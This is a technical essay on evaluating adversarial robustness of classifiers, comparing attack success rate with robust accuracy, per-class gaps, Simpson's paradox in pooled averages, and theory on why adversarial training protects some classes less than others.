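A constant classifier can have a lower robust error than one with no natural error. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem whose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with true labels that alternate between negative and positive in strips as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. If that change is 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that labels every number correctly has a natural error of 0%. But every number lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can change every prediction,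 and both boundary error and robust error are 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a natural error of 50%, a boundary error of 0% and a robust error of 50%.

A classifier that is always correct can still have robust error under the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label after the attacker changes the input. Suppose the attacker moves an input from 0.13 to 0.07, which changes its true label from positive to negative. The classifier correctly outputs "negative", but this counts as an error because the original label was positive. The error-region definition uses the true label of the changed input, so under it the same classifier has no robust error. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the extreme case, in which the attacker may move an input anywhere and a constant function minimises the corrupted-instance error.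 CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is far from this situation, so it is fair to score the model against the original label.

A more ordinary difficulty is that a model can make mistakes that stay the same under attack. The model in the table of 100 cats misclassifies 12 of them under every perturbation. Robust accuracy counts these 12 as failures, while the ASR excludes them. A measure of prediction change over all images would count them as cases where the model resisted the attack. Wang and colleagues reject such a measure for judging whole networks because a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would satisfy it.

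Leaving stable mistakes out has a cost of its own. Suppose retraining turns 20 of the 30 correct but breakable cats into stable mistakes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Boundary error | 30% | 10% |
| ASR | 30/60 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 30% |

The ASR has halved because the model now misclassifies those 20 cats even without an attack. The number of cats it classifies correctly under attack has not increased. A lower ASR is an improvement only if the clean accuracy of the class has not fallen.

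### Equal accuracy at unequal distances

Groups that a model classifies equally well can still differ in stability. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) calls this robustness bias and illustrates it with a toy dataset and two possible decision boundaries. Both boundaries classify every point correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. An attacker with a given budget can push 70% of the points in one subgroup and 30% in the other across the first boundary. For the second, the figure is 30% for both subgroups.

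The formal definition of robustness bias uses the distance $d(x)$ from an input to the nearest decision boundary. A classifier has no robustness bias if, for every budget $\tau$, the probability that a correctly classified input has $d(x) > \tau$ is about the same in each group. When the groups are classes and the attack finds every adversarial example, this probability is 1 minus the class's attack success rate at budget $\tau$.

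The ASR at a single budget is one point on a curve, and the curves of two classes can cross. Suppose half the correctly classified images of class A lie 2/255 from the boundary and half lie 12/255 from it, while every correctly classified image of class B lies 6/255 from it. At a budget of 4/255, the ASR is 50% for A and 0% for B. At 8/255, it is still 50% for A but 100% for B. Which class is more stable therefore depends on the budget.

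Nanda and colleagues define their function as a fraction of the correctly classified members of a group, but they plot it as a fraction of all members. Each curve therefore begins at the group's clean accuracy and gives its robust accuracy at each distance. Their summary score compares the areas under these curves. A group can score badly because its members lie close to the boundary or because the model often misclassifies them, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

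To look for the bias in practice, they used five image-classification tasks and divided the images into 151 groups by class, gender or race. They could calculate the distances exactly for a simple linear model, but this is not feasible for neural networks, so they ran attacks that search for a small successful perturbation, whose size is an upper bound on the distance. On the linear model, each of two attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 of the 151 groups. On five neural networks, the two attacks matched each other in 708 of 755 comparisons. Attack-based estimates therefore usually get the direction of a difference right, though on the linear model they were wrong for about one group in six.

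One of the tasks was to predict an age group from a photograph of a face, using normally trained networks. In every network, predictions were less robust than average for people aged 40 to 60 and more robust for children under 15, which suggests that something in the data causes the difference. For ages 15 to 25 and over 60, the result depended on the network. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a normally trained model may have an ASR of 100% in every class, as Xu and colleagues' baseline did, but distances can still show which classes fail under smaller perturbations.

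### Excessive stability

A prediction should stay the same only when the correct answer does. Part 2 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes stability tests as well suited to inputs whose expected answers are known to be similar. A draft of Part 3 (2025) suggests that testers decide beforehand whether the system should keep its output when the input changes or adjust it within some limit.

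Diochnos and colleagues show this effect exactly in a simple problem. The inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, and the true rule outputs 1 only if certain positions all hold a 1. Suppose the true rule depends on two positions, but the learned rule requires a 1 in those two and in 18 irrelevant ones. The learned rule is stable because it outputs 0 for almost every string. An attacker must flip about 10 digits on average to change its output, so it looks very robust when robustness is measured by prediction change. But the attacker can make it wrong by flipping only about one digit on average, because once both relevant positions hold a 1, the true answer is 1 and the learned rule still outputs 0.

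In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar problem in language models. They distinguish "fickle" adversarial examples, where the meaning stays the same but the prediction changes, from "obstinate" ones, where the meaning changes but the prediction stays the same. Of the three definitions, only error region counts an obstinate example as a failure. The other two don't, because the output still matches both the earlier prediction and the original label.

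They tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. In MNLI the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP it decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. They trained each model normally and also with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. Then they ran two attacks. The synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the prediction changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same.

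| Task and model | Synonym ASR, normal training | Synonym ASR, SAFER | Antonym ASR, normal training | Antonym ASR, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |

SAFER cut the synonym ASR by more than two-thirds in every case and changed clean accuracy by less than two points, which is a clear success by the usual measures. But it also made the models 5 to 11 points more likely to ignore a word that reversed the meaning, a mistake they had often made before the training.

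In a post about the study, Chen traces the idea to earlier work on image classifiers, where the distance used in training did not match the distance at which the true label changes. Automatic synonym lists have the same flaw. Replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning, and a model trained on such pairs learns to ignore important differences.

The evidence is narrower than the main result suggests. Chen and colleagues also tested A2T, a form of ordinary adversarial training for text, and state that it too leaves models more open to antonym attacks, but their figures are mixed. Compared with normal training, A2T raised the antonym ASR by one or two points for RoBERTa but lowered it for BERT, by one point on MNLI and almost nine on QQP. When the attack inserted or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, Chen and colleagues found the trade-off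 on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. An antonym also does not always change the right answer, so in some "successful" attacks the model was right to keep its prediction.

On QQP, the antonym attack was used only on duplicate pairs, because an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into the same one. The antonym attack success rate (ASR) on QQP therefore covers a single class. A model that always answered "duplicate" would have a synonym ASR of 0% in that class, and it would still answer "duplicate" after every antonym substitution.

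### Whether robust accuracy is enough

A sceptic could say that none of this requires a separate measure of stability. People who use a classifier want predictions that are correct and stay correct under attack, and robust accuracy counts those. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* argues on this ground that astuteness is the more appropriate measure for anyone who cares about both properties. Robust accuracy also does not rise when a model turns vulnerable predictions into stable mistakes. And a class's clean and robust accuracy together determine its ASR, so the ASR adds no information to that pair.

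Djilani and colleagues say they prefer the ASR because a ranking by robust accuracy is partly a ranking by clean accuracy.

The cat class in Xu and colleagues' results, with a robust accuracy of 17.3%, shows why the distinction is useful. If the model kept its clean accuracy on cats and became perfectly stable, robust accuracy would rise to 65.2%. If it classified every clean cat image correctly but the ASR stayed at 73%, robust accuracy would rise only to about 27%. Even 27% is probably too high, because the newly recognised cats might well be easier to attack than the rest. Robust accuracy for cats therefore has far more to gain from better stability than from better recognition.

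The attack success rate (ASR) is not independent of accuracy, because the model determines which images enter the denominator. Robust accuracy is the better guide for choosing between two models to deploy. The ASR is useful for finding out why a class is weak when it is reported alongside clean accuracy.

### Other meanings of "stability"

"Stability" describes what the ASR measures, but it is not a standard term for it. Researchers who report the ASR are more likely to call it a measure of robustness or vulnerability, and "robust" is ambiguous. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* uses it to mean that the output does not change, while in "robust accuracy" it means that the output is correct under attack.

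ISO/IEC's draft defines stability as the ability to produce an invariant output under specified perturbations. Testing this requires no labels, because the tester only compares two outputs. For the 100 cat images before retraining, an attacker can change 30 correct predictions and 28 wrong ones, so the failure rate would be 58%. The draft treats the drop in performance as a separate kind of measure, and accuracy on these images drops by 30 points. The ASR is 50%, because the attacker changes 30 of the 60 correct predictions. Like the stability test, it records whether the output changes, but it needs labels to decide which images to include.

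In learning theory, stability is a property of a training algorithm, not of a trained classifier. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's loss only slightly. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to bound the difference between a model's performance on training data and on new data. An algorithm can be stable in this sense and still produce classifiers that small perturbations fool.

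The same paper defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a prediction is correct after a random perturbation, but then describes it as the probability that the prediction remains unchanged. These probabilities can differ. If a model labels a cat as a dog under every perturbation, the probability of a correct output is 0 and the probability of an unchanged output is 1. Some researchers also use "stability" for a third property, that a model's scores vary little from one training checkpoint to the next.

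## How an average can improve while a class gets worse

Most comparisons between models use an average, which can improve while one or more classes get worse. With fixed class weights, this happens when the gains in some classes outweigh the losses in others. The class weights in the pooled attack success rate (ASR) depend on the model, so this average can improve even if every class gets worse.

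### Gains and losses that cancel

Let $m_k$ be a result for class $k$, such as its robust accuracy or its ASR, and let $w_k$ be the weight of the class. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for every model. The average is then $\bar m = \sum_k w_k m_k$, and the change from one model to another is

$$\Delta \bar m = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta m_k$$

The change in an average attack success rate (ASR) shows only the weighted total of the per-class changes. For example, on a dataset with ten classes, the class-mean ASR, which is the unweighted average of the per-class rates, falls by 5 points whenever the ten changes add up to −50 points. Every class may have fallen by 5 points, or one may have risen by 30 points while the other nine fell by about 8.9 each. If every class started at 50%, the second case would leave one class at 80% and the rest at about 41%, but the average would be 45% in both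 cases.

The same sum can show what happened to classes that a paper does not discuss. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10 twice, using softened labels, which set the target probability for the true class below 1. The target was 0.8 for every class in the first run, and 0.95 for the hard classes and 0.65 for the easy ones in the second.

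Average robust accuracy under PGD rose only slightly, from 52.12% to 52.36%, while accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, a combined gain of 14.2 points. A rise of 0.24 points in the average over ten classes is a total gain of 2.4 points, so the other eight classes must have lost 11.8 points in total, an average of about 1.5 each.

The average can change even less while individual classes change more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, trained a PGD-trained network for two more epochs (passes through the training data), with more weight on the classes that were doing badly. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.46% before and 52.47% after. The lowest robust accuracy of any class rose from 24.4% to 36.9%. The class that started at 24.4% therefore gained at least 12.5 points, and the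 other nine lost at least 12.4 points in total. A leaderboard that ranks by the average would put the two models about level. If a developer replaced the second model with the first, the leaderboard would not show that the weakest class had fallen back to 24.4%.

The same pattern occurs outside adversarial training. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) cites earlier work in which random cropping, a routine way of varying training images, improved average accuracy on ordinary test images but significantly lowered it for certain classes.

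### The most that one class can contribute

A class that makes up a share β of the test set can change overall accuracy by at most β, because its own accuracy can change by at most 100 points. The limit is 10 points for a class in CIFAR-10, 1 point in CIFAR-100, and 0.1 points in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

On CIFAR-100, a network that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES had an average robust accuracy of 23.57% under AutoAttack. It correctly classified 1 of the 100 test images in its weakest class. Classifying all 100 correctly would raise the average by 0.99 points, about as much as a modest change in training settings might. If the network misclassified that one image too, the average would fall by 0.01 points.

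Datasets collected outside the laboratory are often unbalanced, and the rare classes can be the important ones. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) gives an example from a different kind of attack, which corrupts the training data instead of the input. The model identified vehicles from street recordings, about 3% of which were trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings in the training data as cars, the model labelled about 96% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every truck could have lowered it by at most about 3 points, and a model that always predicted "car" would have scored about 84%.

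For the pooled ASR, the limit depends on the class's share of the correctly classified examples, so a poorly recognised class counts for even less. Cats are 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, but they were only 652 (7.7%) of the roughly 8,450 images that Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained model classified correctly.

### Pooled and class-mean success rates

The pooled ASR divides all successful attacks by all correctly classified examples. With $c_k$ correctly classified examples in class $k$, it is

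$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_k c_k\,\mathrm{ASR}_k}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the ASR this way. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that recognise targets in radar images, instead computes a rate for each class and uses the plain average of those rates, a class-mean ASR, as its main measure. A reader who sees "ASR" in a results table has to check the definition to know which of the two it is.

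When all classes have the same number of test examples, each class's weight in the pooled ASR is proportional to its clean accuracy $A_k$. The two averages are then related by

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pooled}} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{mean}} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A_k, \mathrm{ASR}_k)}{\bar A}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average clean accuracy and Cov is the covariance across classes. The covariance is negative when the classes that the model recognises least well are also the easiest to attack. The pooled ASR is then lower than the class-mean ASR.

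The four classes for which Xu and colleagues reported both errors follow this pattern. The attack succeeded on 1,500 of their 3,258 correctly classified images, a pooled ASR of 46.0%. The average of the four class rates is higher, at 48.6%, because cats, with a rate of 73%, have the fewest correctly classified images and so count least in the pooled rate.

The pooled ASR is the chance that an attack succeeds on an image drawn at random from those the model classifies correctly. The class-mean ASR is the chance of success when a class is drawn at random first, and then a correctly classified image from that class. It gives a class with ten correct images as much weight as a class with 950, so chance results on a few images in a poorly recognised class can change it noticeably. The pooled ASR avoids that problem, but it excludes images that the model already misclassifies. If those images come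 mostly from a vulnerable class, the pooled ASR falls because the model has become less accurate.

### Simpson's paradox

In a constructed example, two classes have 1,000 test images each. Model B has a higher ASR than model A in both classes and recognises far fewer images of the second class.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, correct before the attack | 950 | 950 |
| Class 1, successful attacks | 285 (30%) | 304 (32%) |
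| Class 2, correct before the attack | 800 | 500 |
| Class 2, successful attacks | 560 (70%) | 360 (72%) |
| Pooled ASR | 845/1,750 = 48.3% | 664/1,450 = 45.8% |
| Class-mean ASR | 50% | 52% |
| Robust accuracy | 905/2,000 = 45.3% | 786/2,000 = 39.3% |

Each class is easier to attack in model B than in model A, and model B classifies 119 fewer images correctly under attack. Model B still appears more stable by pooled ASR.

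This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that has the same direction in every group reverses when the groups are combined, because the mix of groups has changed. Class 2, whose images are the most vulnerable, makes up 46% of model A's correct images (800 of 1,750) but only 34% of model B's (500 of 1,450).

The change in the pooled ASR can be split into two parts. Writing $w_k$ for the share of class $k$ in the pool,

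$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k w_k^A\,\Delta\mathrm{ASR}_k + \sum_k \Delta w_k\,\mathrm{ASR}_k^B$$

The first sum uses model A's weights and counts only the changes within classes. The rates in both classes rose by 2 points, so this sum is +2. The second sum counts the change in the mix of classes and is −4.5. Together they give the observed fall of 2.5 points.

An average with fixed weights cannot reverse in this way, because if every $\Delta m_k$ is positive, their weighted sum is positive too. The class-mean ASR and robust accuracy on a given test set both have fixed weights, so both correctly show model B as worse. A tester who wants to keep the pooled ASR can apply model A's weights to both models, as demographers do when they compare death rates between countries with different age structures. Model B's pooled ASR is then 50.3%, and model A's is 48.3%.

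The effect is usually much smaller with ten classes than in the constructed case, which has only two classes and needs the clean accuracy of one to fall by 30 points. If Xu and colleagues' model misclassified 100 of the 652 cats it now classifies correctly, and the ASR for cats stayed at 73%, the pooled ASR would fall by only about 0.3 points. Simpson's paradox is therefore a danger mainly when two models have nearly the same pooled ASR, or when one of them recognises several vulnerable classes much less well than the other does. Readers can easily check both conditions if the tester publishes clean accuracy by class.

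### Four defences on CIFAR-10

Gains and losses that cancel are easier to find in published results. Tian and colleagues trained WideResNet-32-10 networks with four methods and measured their robust accuracy in every class under PGD. The methods were Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarial training, TRADES, and two later methods, MART and HE. MART puts extra emphasis on the training examples that the model misclassifies. HE (hypersphere embedding) makes the network's output depend on the angles between its internal vectors and not on their lengths.

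| Class | Mądry | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
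| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Average | 52.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

The average rises at every step from left to right, but some classes fall each time. From standard adversarial training to TRADES, bird loses 1.3 points and truck 1.2. From TRADES to MART, airplane loses 3.3 points, automobile 2.6, deer 2.9 and dog 0.4. From MART to HE, bird loses 4.1 points and cat 0.9.

From TRADES to MART, six classes gained a total of 28.3 points and four lost a total of 9.2, so the losses cancelled about a third of the gains. The net gain is 19.1 points, or 1.9 per class, and the bottom row shows only this average. The smallest loss, for dog, is only 4 images and could easily be sampling error.

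The average can rise without any class getting worse. Moving directly from standard adversarial training to MART, or to HE, raises robust accuracy in all ten classes under this attack. In the other four of the six possible pairs of methods, at least one class loses robust accuracy.

Even the two pairs without a loss depend on the attack. Tian and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger, modified version of PGD. The average for standard adversarial training barely changed, from 52.1% to 51.8%, but at the attack's most effective setting the average for HE fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. Deer, the class that had gained the most from MART to HE, fell from 47.9% to 23.0%. Under the stronger attack, HE is below standard adversarial training on average and in seven of the ten classes.

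MART's lead over TRADES on the average also disappears, with 54.3% for MART against 54.6% for TRADES. The same four classes are still worse under MART. Ordinary PGD had made MART look too good on two weak classes. The loss for deer grows from 2.9 points to 8.1, and the advantage for cat shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.1.

### Why lower robust accuracy need not mean a higher ASR

When TRADES replaced standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on birds fell from 39.1% to 37.8%. This could mean that birds became easier to attack, or that the model recognised fewer birds even without an attack.

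Since $1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k = R_k/A_k$, the ASR of a class rises from model A to model B only if

$$\frac{R_k^B}{R_k^A} < \frac{A_k^B}{A_k^A}$$

In words, robust accuracy must fall by a larger proportion than clean accuracy. For birds, the left side is 37.8/39.1, or 0.967. If their clean accuracy fell by more than 3.3% of its value, for example from 78% to 75%, the remaining correct predictions became slightly more stable. For trucks, the left side is 0.982, so a fall of more than 1.8% would have the same effect.

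Falls of that size are plausible. On RobustBench, the TRADES model's clean accuracy is 2.5% lower, in relative terms, than that of Mądry and colleagues' model. Tian and colleagues trained different networks, so this comparison only indicates the likely scale. If clean accuracy on birds and trucks had fallen in the same proportion, the ASR would have risen slightly for birds and fallen slightly for trucks, although both classes lost robust accuracy.

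In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) measured a case in which the two diverge, though for a whole test set rather than for single classes. Their models use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attack can change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours. They compared ordinary PGD training with a version that also limits the difference between men's and women's average predicted probability of a high income. Both used the same attack in training.

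| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | PGD | 74.02% | 71.88% | 2.37% |
| Logistic regression | PGD with the limit | 69.14% | 67.30% | 1.94% |
| Small neural network | PGD | 77.53% | 74.20% | 3.30% |
| Small neural network | PGD with the limit | 74.32% | 71.09% | 3.03% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, high earners and others. For logistic regression, the limit lowered balanced accuracy by 4.9 points without an attack and by 4.6 points under attack, and the ASR also fell. The predictions became less accurate but slightly more stable, although the drop under attack would look like a loss of robustness on its own. For the neural network, the ASR fell by less than it varied between the three training runs, so it is safer to say that stability did not change while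 accuracy fell.

The two columns also weight the classes differently. Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally, but the ASR is pooled over all correct predictions, so it mostly reflects people who are not high earners, who make up most of the data. A rise in the ASR for high earners could therefore go unnoticed unless the ASR is reported separately for each class.

### What the lowest accuracies can prove

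To tell whether a class's ASR rose, a tester ideally needs that class's clean and robust accuracy under both models. Papers that compare training methods often print only the average and the lowest class accuracy and show the other classes in a chart, though the printed numbers are sometimes enough.

Suppose the lowest per-class robust accuracy is 27% in model A and 19% in model B. The weakest class in model B may not be the weakest in model A, but its robust accuracy in model A was at least 27%, so it fell by at least 8 points. If the lowest robust accuracy rises instead, other classes may still have fallen.

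A similar argument gives limits on the ASR. Let $j$ be the class with the lowest robust accuracy in model B, and write $R_{\min}$ and $A_{\min}$ for the lowest robust and lowest clean accuracy that a model has in any class. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_j^A \le 1 - R_{\min}^A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_j^B \ge 1 - \frac{R_{\min}^B}{A_{\min}^B}$$

The upper limit for model A's ASR assumes that the model classified every clean image of the class correctly. The lower limit for model B's ASR assumes that the class also had the lowest clean accuracy. If model B's lower limit is above model A's upper limit, the ASR of class $j$ must have risen.

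Three published comparisons on CIFAR-10 can be tested this way, all of which used AutoAttack or an adaptive version of it. *TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) compared several methods designed to protect weak classes, including FRL (Xu and colleagues) and BAT (Sun and colleagues). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared a TRADES model with the same model after further training with FRL. Zhao and colleagues compared TRADES with AdaAD, which trains a small network to imitate a larger robust one. In each row below, the second model has the higher average robust accuracy.

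| Models compared | Average robust accuracy | Pooled ASR | Lowest robust accuracy | ASR of the second model's weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL → BAT | 45.32% → 46.01% | 45.3% → 47.1% | 26.71% → 18.50% | at most 73.3% → at least 74.8% |
| TRADES with FRL → TRADES alone | 49.97% → 52.51% | 39.7% → 38.2% | 35.4% → 23.2% | at most 64.6% → at least 65.4% |
| TRADES → AdaAD | 48.17% → 50.91% | 40.9% → 39.9% | 25.9% → 24.7% | at most 74.1% → at least 63.7% |

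BAT beats FRL by 0.7 points on average robust accuracy, but the robust accuracy of its weakest class is at least about 8 points lower than under FRL, and that class's ASR is higher. The pooled ASR is also higher, which gives some sign of the problem. BAT's average robust accuracy is higher because its clean accuracy is 86.91%, against 82.89% for FRL, even though its correct predictions are less stable overall. These figures are means over five training runs, so the limits apply to a typical run and not necessarily to each one.

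The second comparison is more troubling because TRADES alone has both the higher average robust accuracy and the lower pooled ASR, so a developer who relied on either would choose it over the version with FRL. But in its weakest class, robust accuracy is at least 12.2 points lower, and an attack on a correctly classified image is more likely to succeed. The true difference in ASR is almost certainly much larger than the 0.8 points between the two limits. If the model with FRL had a clean accuracy of 80% on that class instead of the assumed 100%, its ASR would be at most 56%.

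For AdaAD, some class lost at least 1.2 points of robust accuracy when the average rose by 2.7. The limits on the ASR overlap, so they don't show whether that class became easier or harder to attack. Determining that would require the class's clean accuracy under both models.

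## Why adversarial training protects classes unequally

Adversarial training minimises an average loss. When better protection for one class means worse protection for another, training makes whichever change lowers the average, and the same classes tend to end up less protected each time. Which classes these are depends on how much their images vary, how closely they resemble other classes and how many training images they have.

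### Two classes of unequal width

Xu and colleagues proved that one class can fare worse than the other even when both have the same number of examples. In their theorem, an input has $d$ features, each following a normal distribution. The mean is $-\eta$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ in one class, and the mean is $\eta$ and the standard deviation $K\sigma$ in the other, with $K > 1$. The second class is more spread out, so more of its examples fall close to the first. The classifier is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

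Xu and colleagues compared the linear classifier with the lowest average clean error (the normal classifier) and the one with the lowest average robust error at a budget $\varepsilon < \eta$ (the robust classifier). Their clean errors on the wide class are, in that order,

$$\Phi\left(-KA + \sqrt{A^2 + q}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(-KB + \sqrt{B^2 + q} - \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon}{K\sigma}\right)$$

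Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, $q = 2\ln K/(K^2-1)$, $A = 2\sqrt{d}\,\eta/((K^2-1)\sigma)$, and $B$ is $A$ with $\eta - \varepsilon$ in place of $\eta$. The second error is always larger than the first. The robust classifier has the lower clean error on the narrow class.

In the proof, both classifiers give every feature the same weight, so they differ only in their threshold. The attacker does best by shifting every feature by ε towards the other class. Minimising robust error is therefore equivalent to minimising clean error with the two means moved closer together, to $-(\eta-\varepsilon)$ and $\eta-\varepsilon$. As the means approach each other, the best threshold moves towards the wide class.

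A case with one feature shows the size of the effect. Let the means be −2 and +2, the standard deviations 1 and 2, and the budget 0.5. The classifier predicts the wide class for any value above its threshold $t$. Clean error is lowest where the two classes are equally dense, which gives

$$4(t+2)^2 = (t-2)^2 + 8\ln 2$$

The solution between the means is $t = -0.34$. For the robust classifier, the means become −1.5 and +1.5, and replacing 2 with 1.5 in the same equation gives $t = -0.08$.

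The threshold moves because the narrow class is more tightly packed. Before the attack, both classes have a density of about 0.10 at −0.34. After the attack shifts each class by 0.5 towards the other, the density there is 0.20 for the narrow class and 0.13 for the wide one. Raising the threshold slightly then corrects about three narrow-class examples for every two wide-class examples it misclassifies. Raising it further keeps reducing the total number of errors until the threshold reaches −0.08.

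| | Normal classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Narrow class, clean error | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Narrow class, robust error | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Narrow class, ASR | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Wide class, clean error | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Wide class, robust error | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Wide class, ASR | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| Average robust error | 15.1% | 14.6% |

The wide class gets worse on all three measures, although average robust error and pooled ASR both fall, the latter from 7.2% to 6.4%. Adversarial training also reverses the order of the classes by ASR. The narrow class has the higher ASR under the normal classifier because more of its correctly classified examples lie within 0.5 of the threshold.

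In Xu and colleagues' example, adversarial training widens the gap in clean error between the classes from 7.3 to 12.1 points, while average clean error hardly changes, from 8.5% to 8.8%. The wider gap here is therefore not merely a side effect of the lower clean accuracy that adversarial training usually brings.

A larger budget makes the trade-off more lopsided. With a budget of 1, the normal classifier has a robust error of about 25% in both classes. The robust classifier raises the threshold to +0.24, which increases robust error to 35% in the wide class and reduces it to 11% in the narrow one. This lowers the average robust error by only 2.3 points and creates a 24-point gap between the classes.

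*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related theorem about individual examples. The paper measures an example's difficulty by how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input, and shows that adversarial perturbations increase difficulty more for examples near the decision boundary than for those far from it.

### Where the linear model and CIFAR-10 part ways

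In the linear model, adversarial training leaves the wide class less robust than normal training does. None of the four CIFAR-10 classes in Xu and colleagues' table became less robust, and even the robust error of cats fell from 100% to 82.7%. This is probably because training can only move the threshold in the linear model, while a neural network can also change which features it relies on, and features that are hard to disturb help every class.

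The theorem also wrongly predicts that clean error will fall for the easy class. The clean error for cars rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. The theorem is therefore more reliable for identifying which class gains least from adversarial training than for predicting whether a class gains or loses.

The result does not depend entirely on the classifier being linear. Xu and colleagues also simulated two classes with two features each, and a small neural network moved its boundary towards the wide class much as a linear classifier did. But a model with only two classes cannot show whether cats are less well protected because cat photographs vary a great deal or because some of them look like dogs.

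### Similar classes

Benz and colleagues favoured the second explanation, conjecturing that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. Their confusion matrix for a CIFAR-10 network was nearly symmetric, with cats mistaken for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five related ones, most errors were between classes in the same group. The network often confused one kind of person with another, but almost never a person with a reptile.

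Tian and colleagues studied how adversarially trained networks confuse classes under attack on six datasets. On MNIST (handwritten digits), where overall robust accuracy exceeded 95%, the largest gap in robust accuracy between two classes was 6 points. The gap reached 40 to 50 points on the harder datasets among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (larger photographs of similar subjects) and SVHN (house numbers). On ImageNet, it grew during training to as much as 80 points. They plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the gaps across all classes may be larger.

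The confusions were roughly symmetric on all six datasets and mostly between classes that look alike. On SVHN, the networks often misclassified 6s as 8s and 8s as 6s. On STL-10, they almost never misclassified dogs as trucks.

Symmetric confusion between two classes alone cannot explain why one is weaker than the other. If cats and dogs were confused only with each other, and equally often, they would be equally weak. Automobiles and trucks are also easy to confuse, yet both are among the most robust classes in CIFAR-10. A class may need several close neighbours to be weak. Under attack, Tian and colleagues' TRADES network misclassified cats as frogs, deer and birds as well as dogs.

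The clearest test of this idea comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *DAFA*. They adversarially trained classifiers on two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes, one with cat and four other animals, the other with cat and four classes that are not animals. The cat images were the same in both sets, but cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first set and the highest in the second. Variation among the cat images therefore cannot explain the difference.

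Lee and colleagues also extended the Gaussian theorem to cover varying distances between the two classes. As the distance grows, both the wide class's error and the error gap between the classes shrink. In the one-feature case above, moving the narrow class's mean from −2 to −4 would lower the wide class's robust error from 21.5% to 6.3% and the gap from about 14 points to less than 4. Experiments on pairs of real classes agreed with the theorem. The classifiers recognised birds least well when the other class was deer, better with horses and best with trucks, and the error gap shrank in the same order.

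Across all ten classes, Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others but showed no relation to its variance. This counts against unequal variance as the main cause on CIFAR-10. The finding is weaker evidence than the five-class experiment because they measured distance inside a network trained with TRADES. A network that confuses two classes will tend to place them close together, so we would expect some correlation between distance and accuracy. Ten classes is also a small sample for ruling out an effect of variance.

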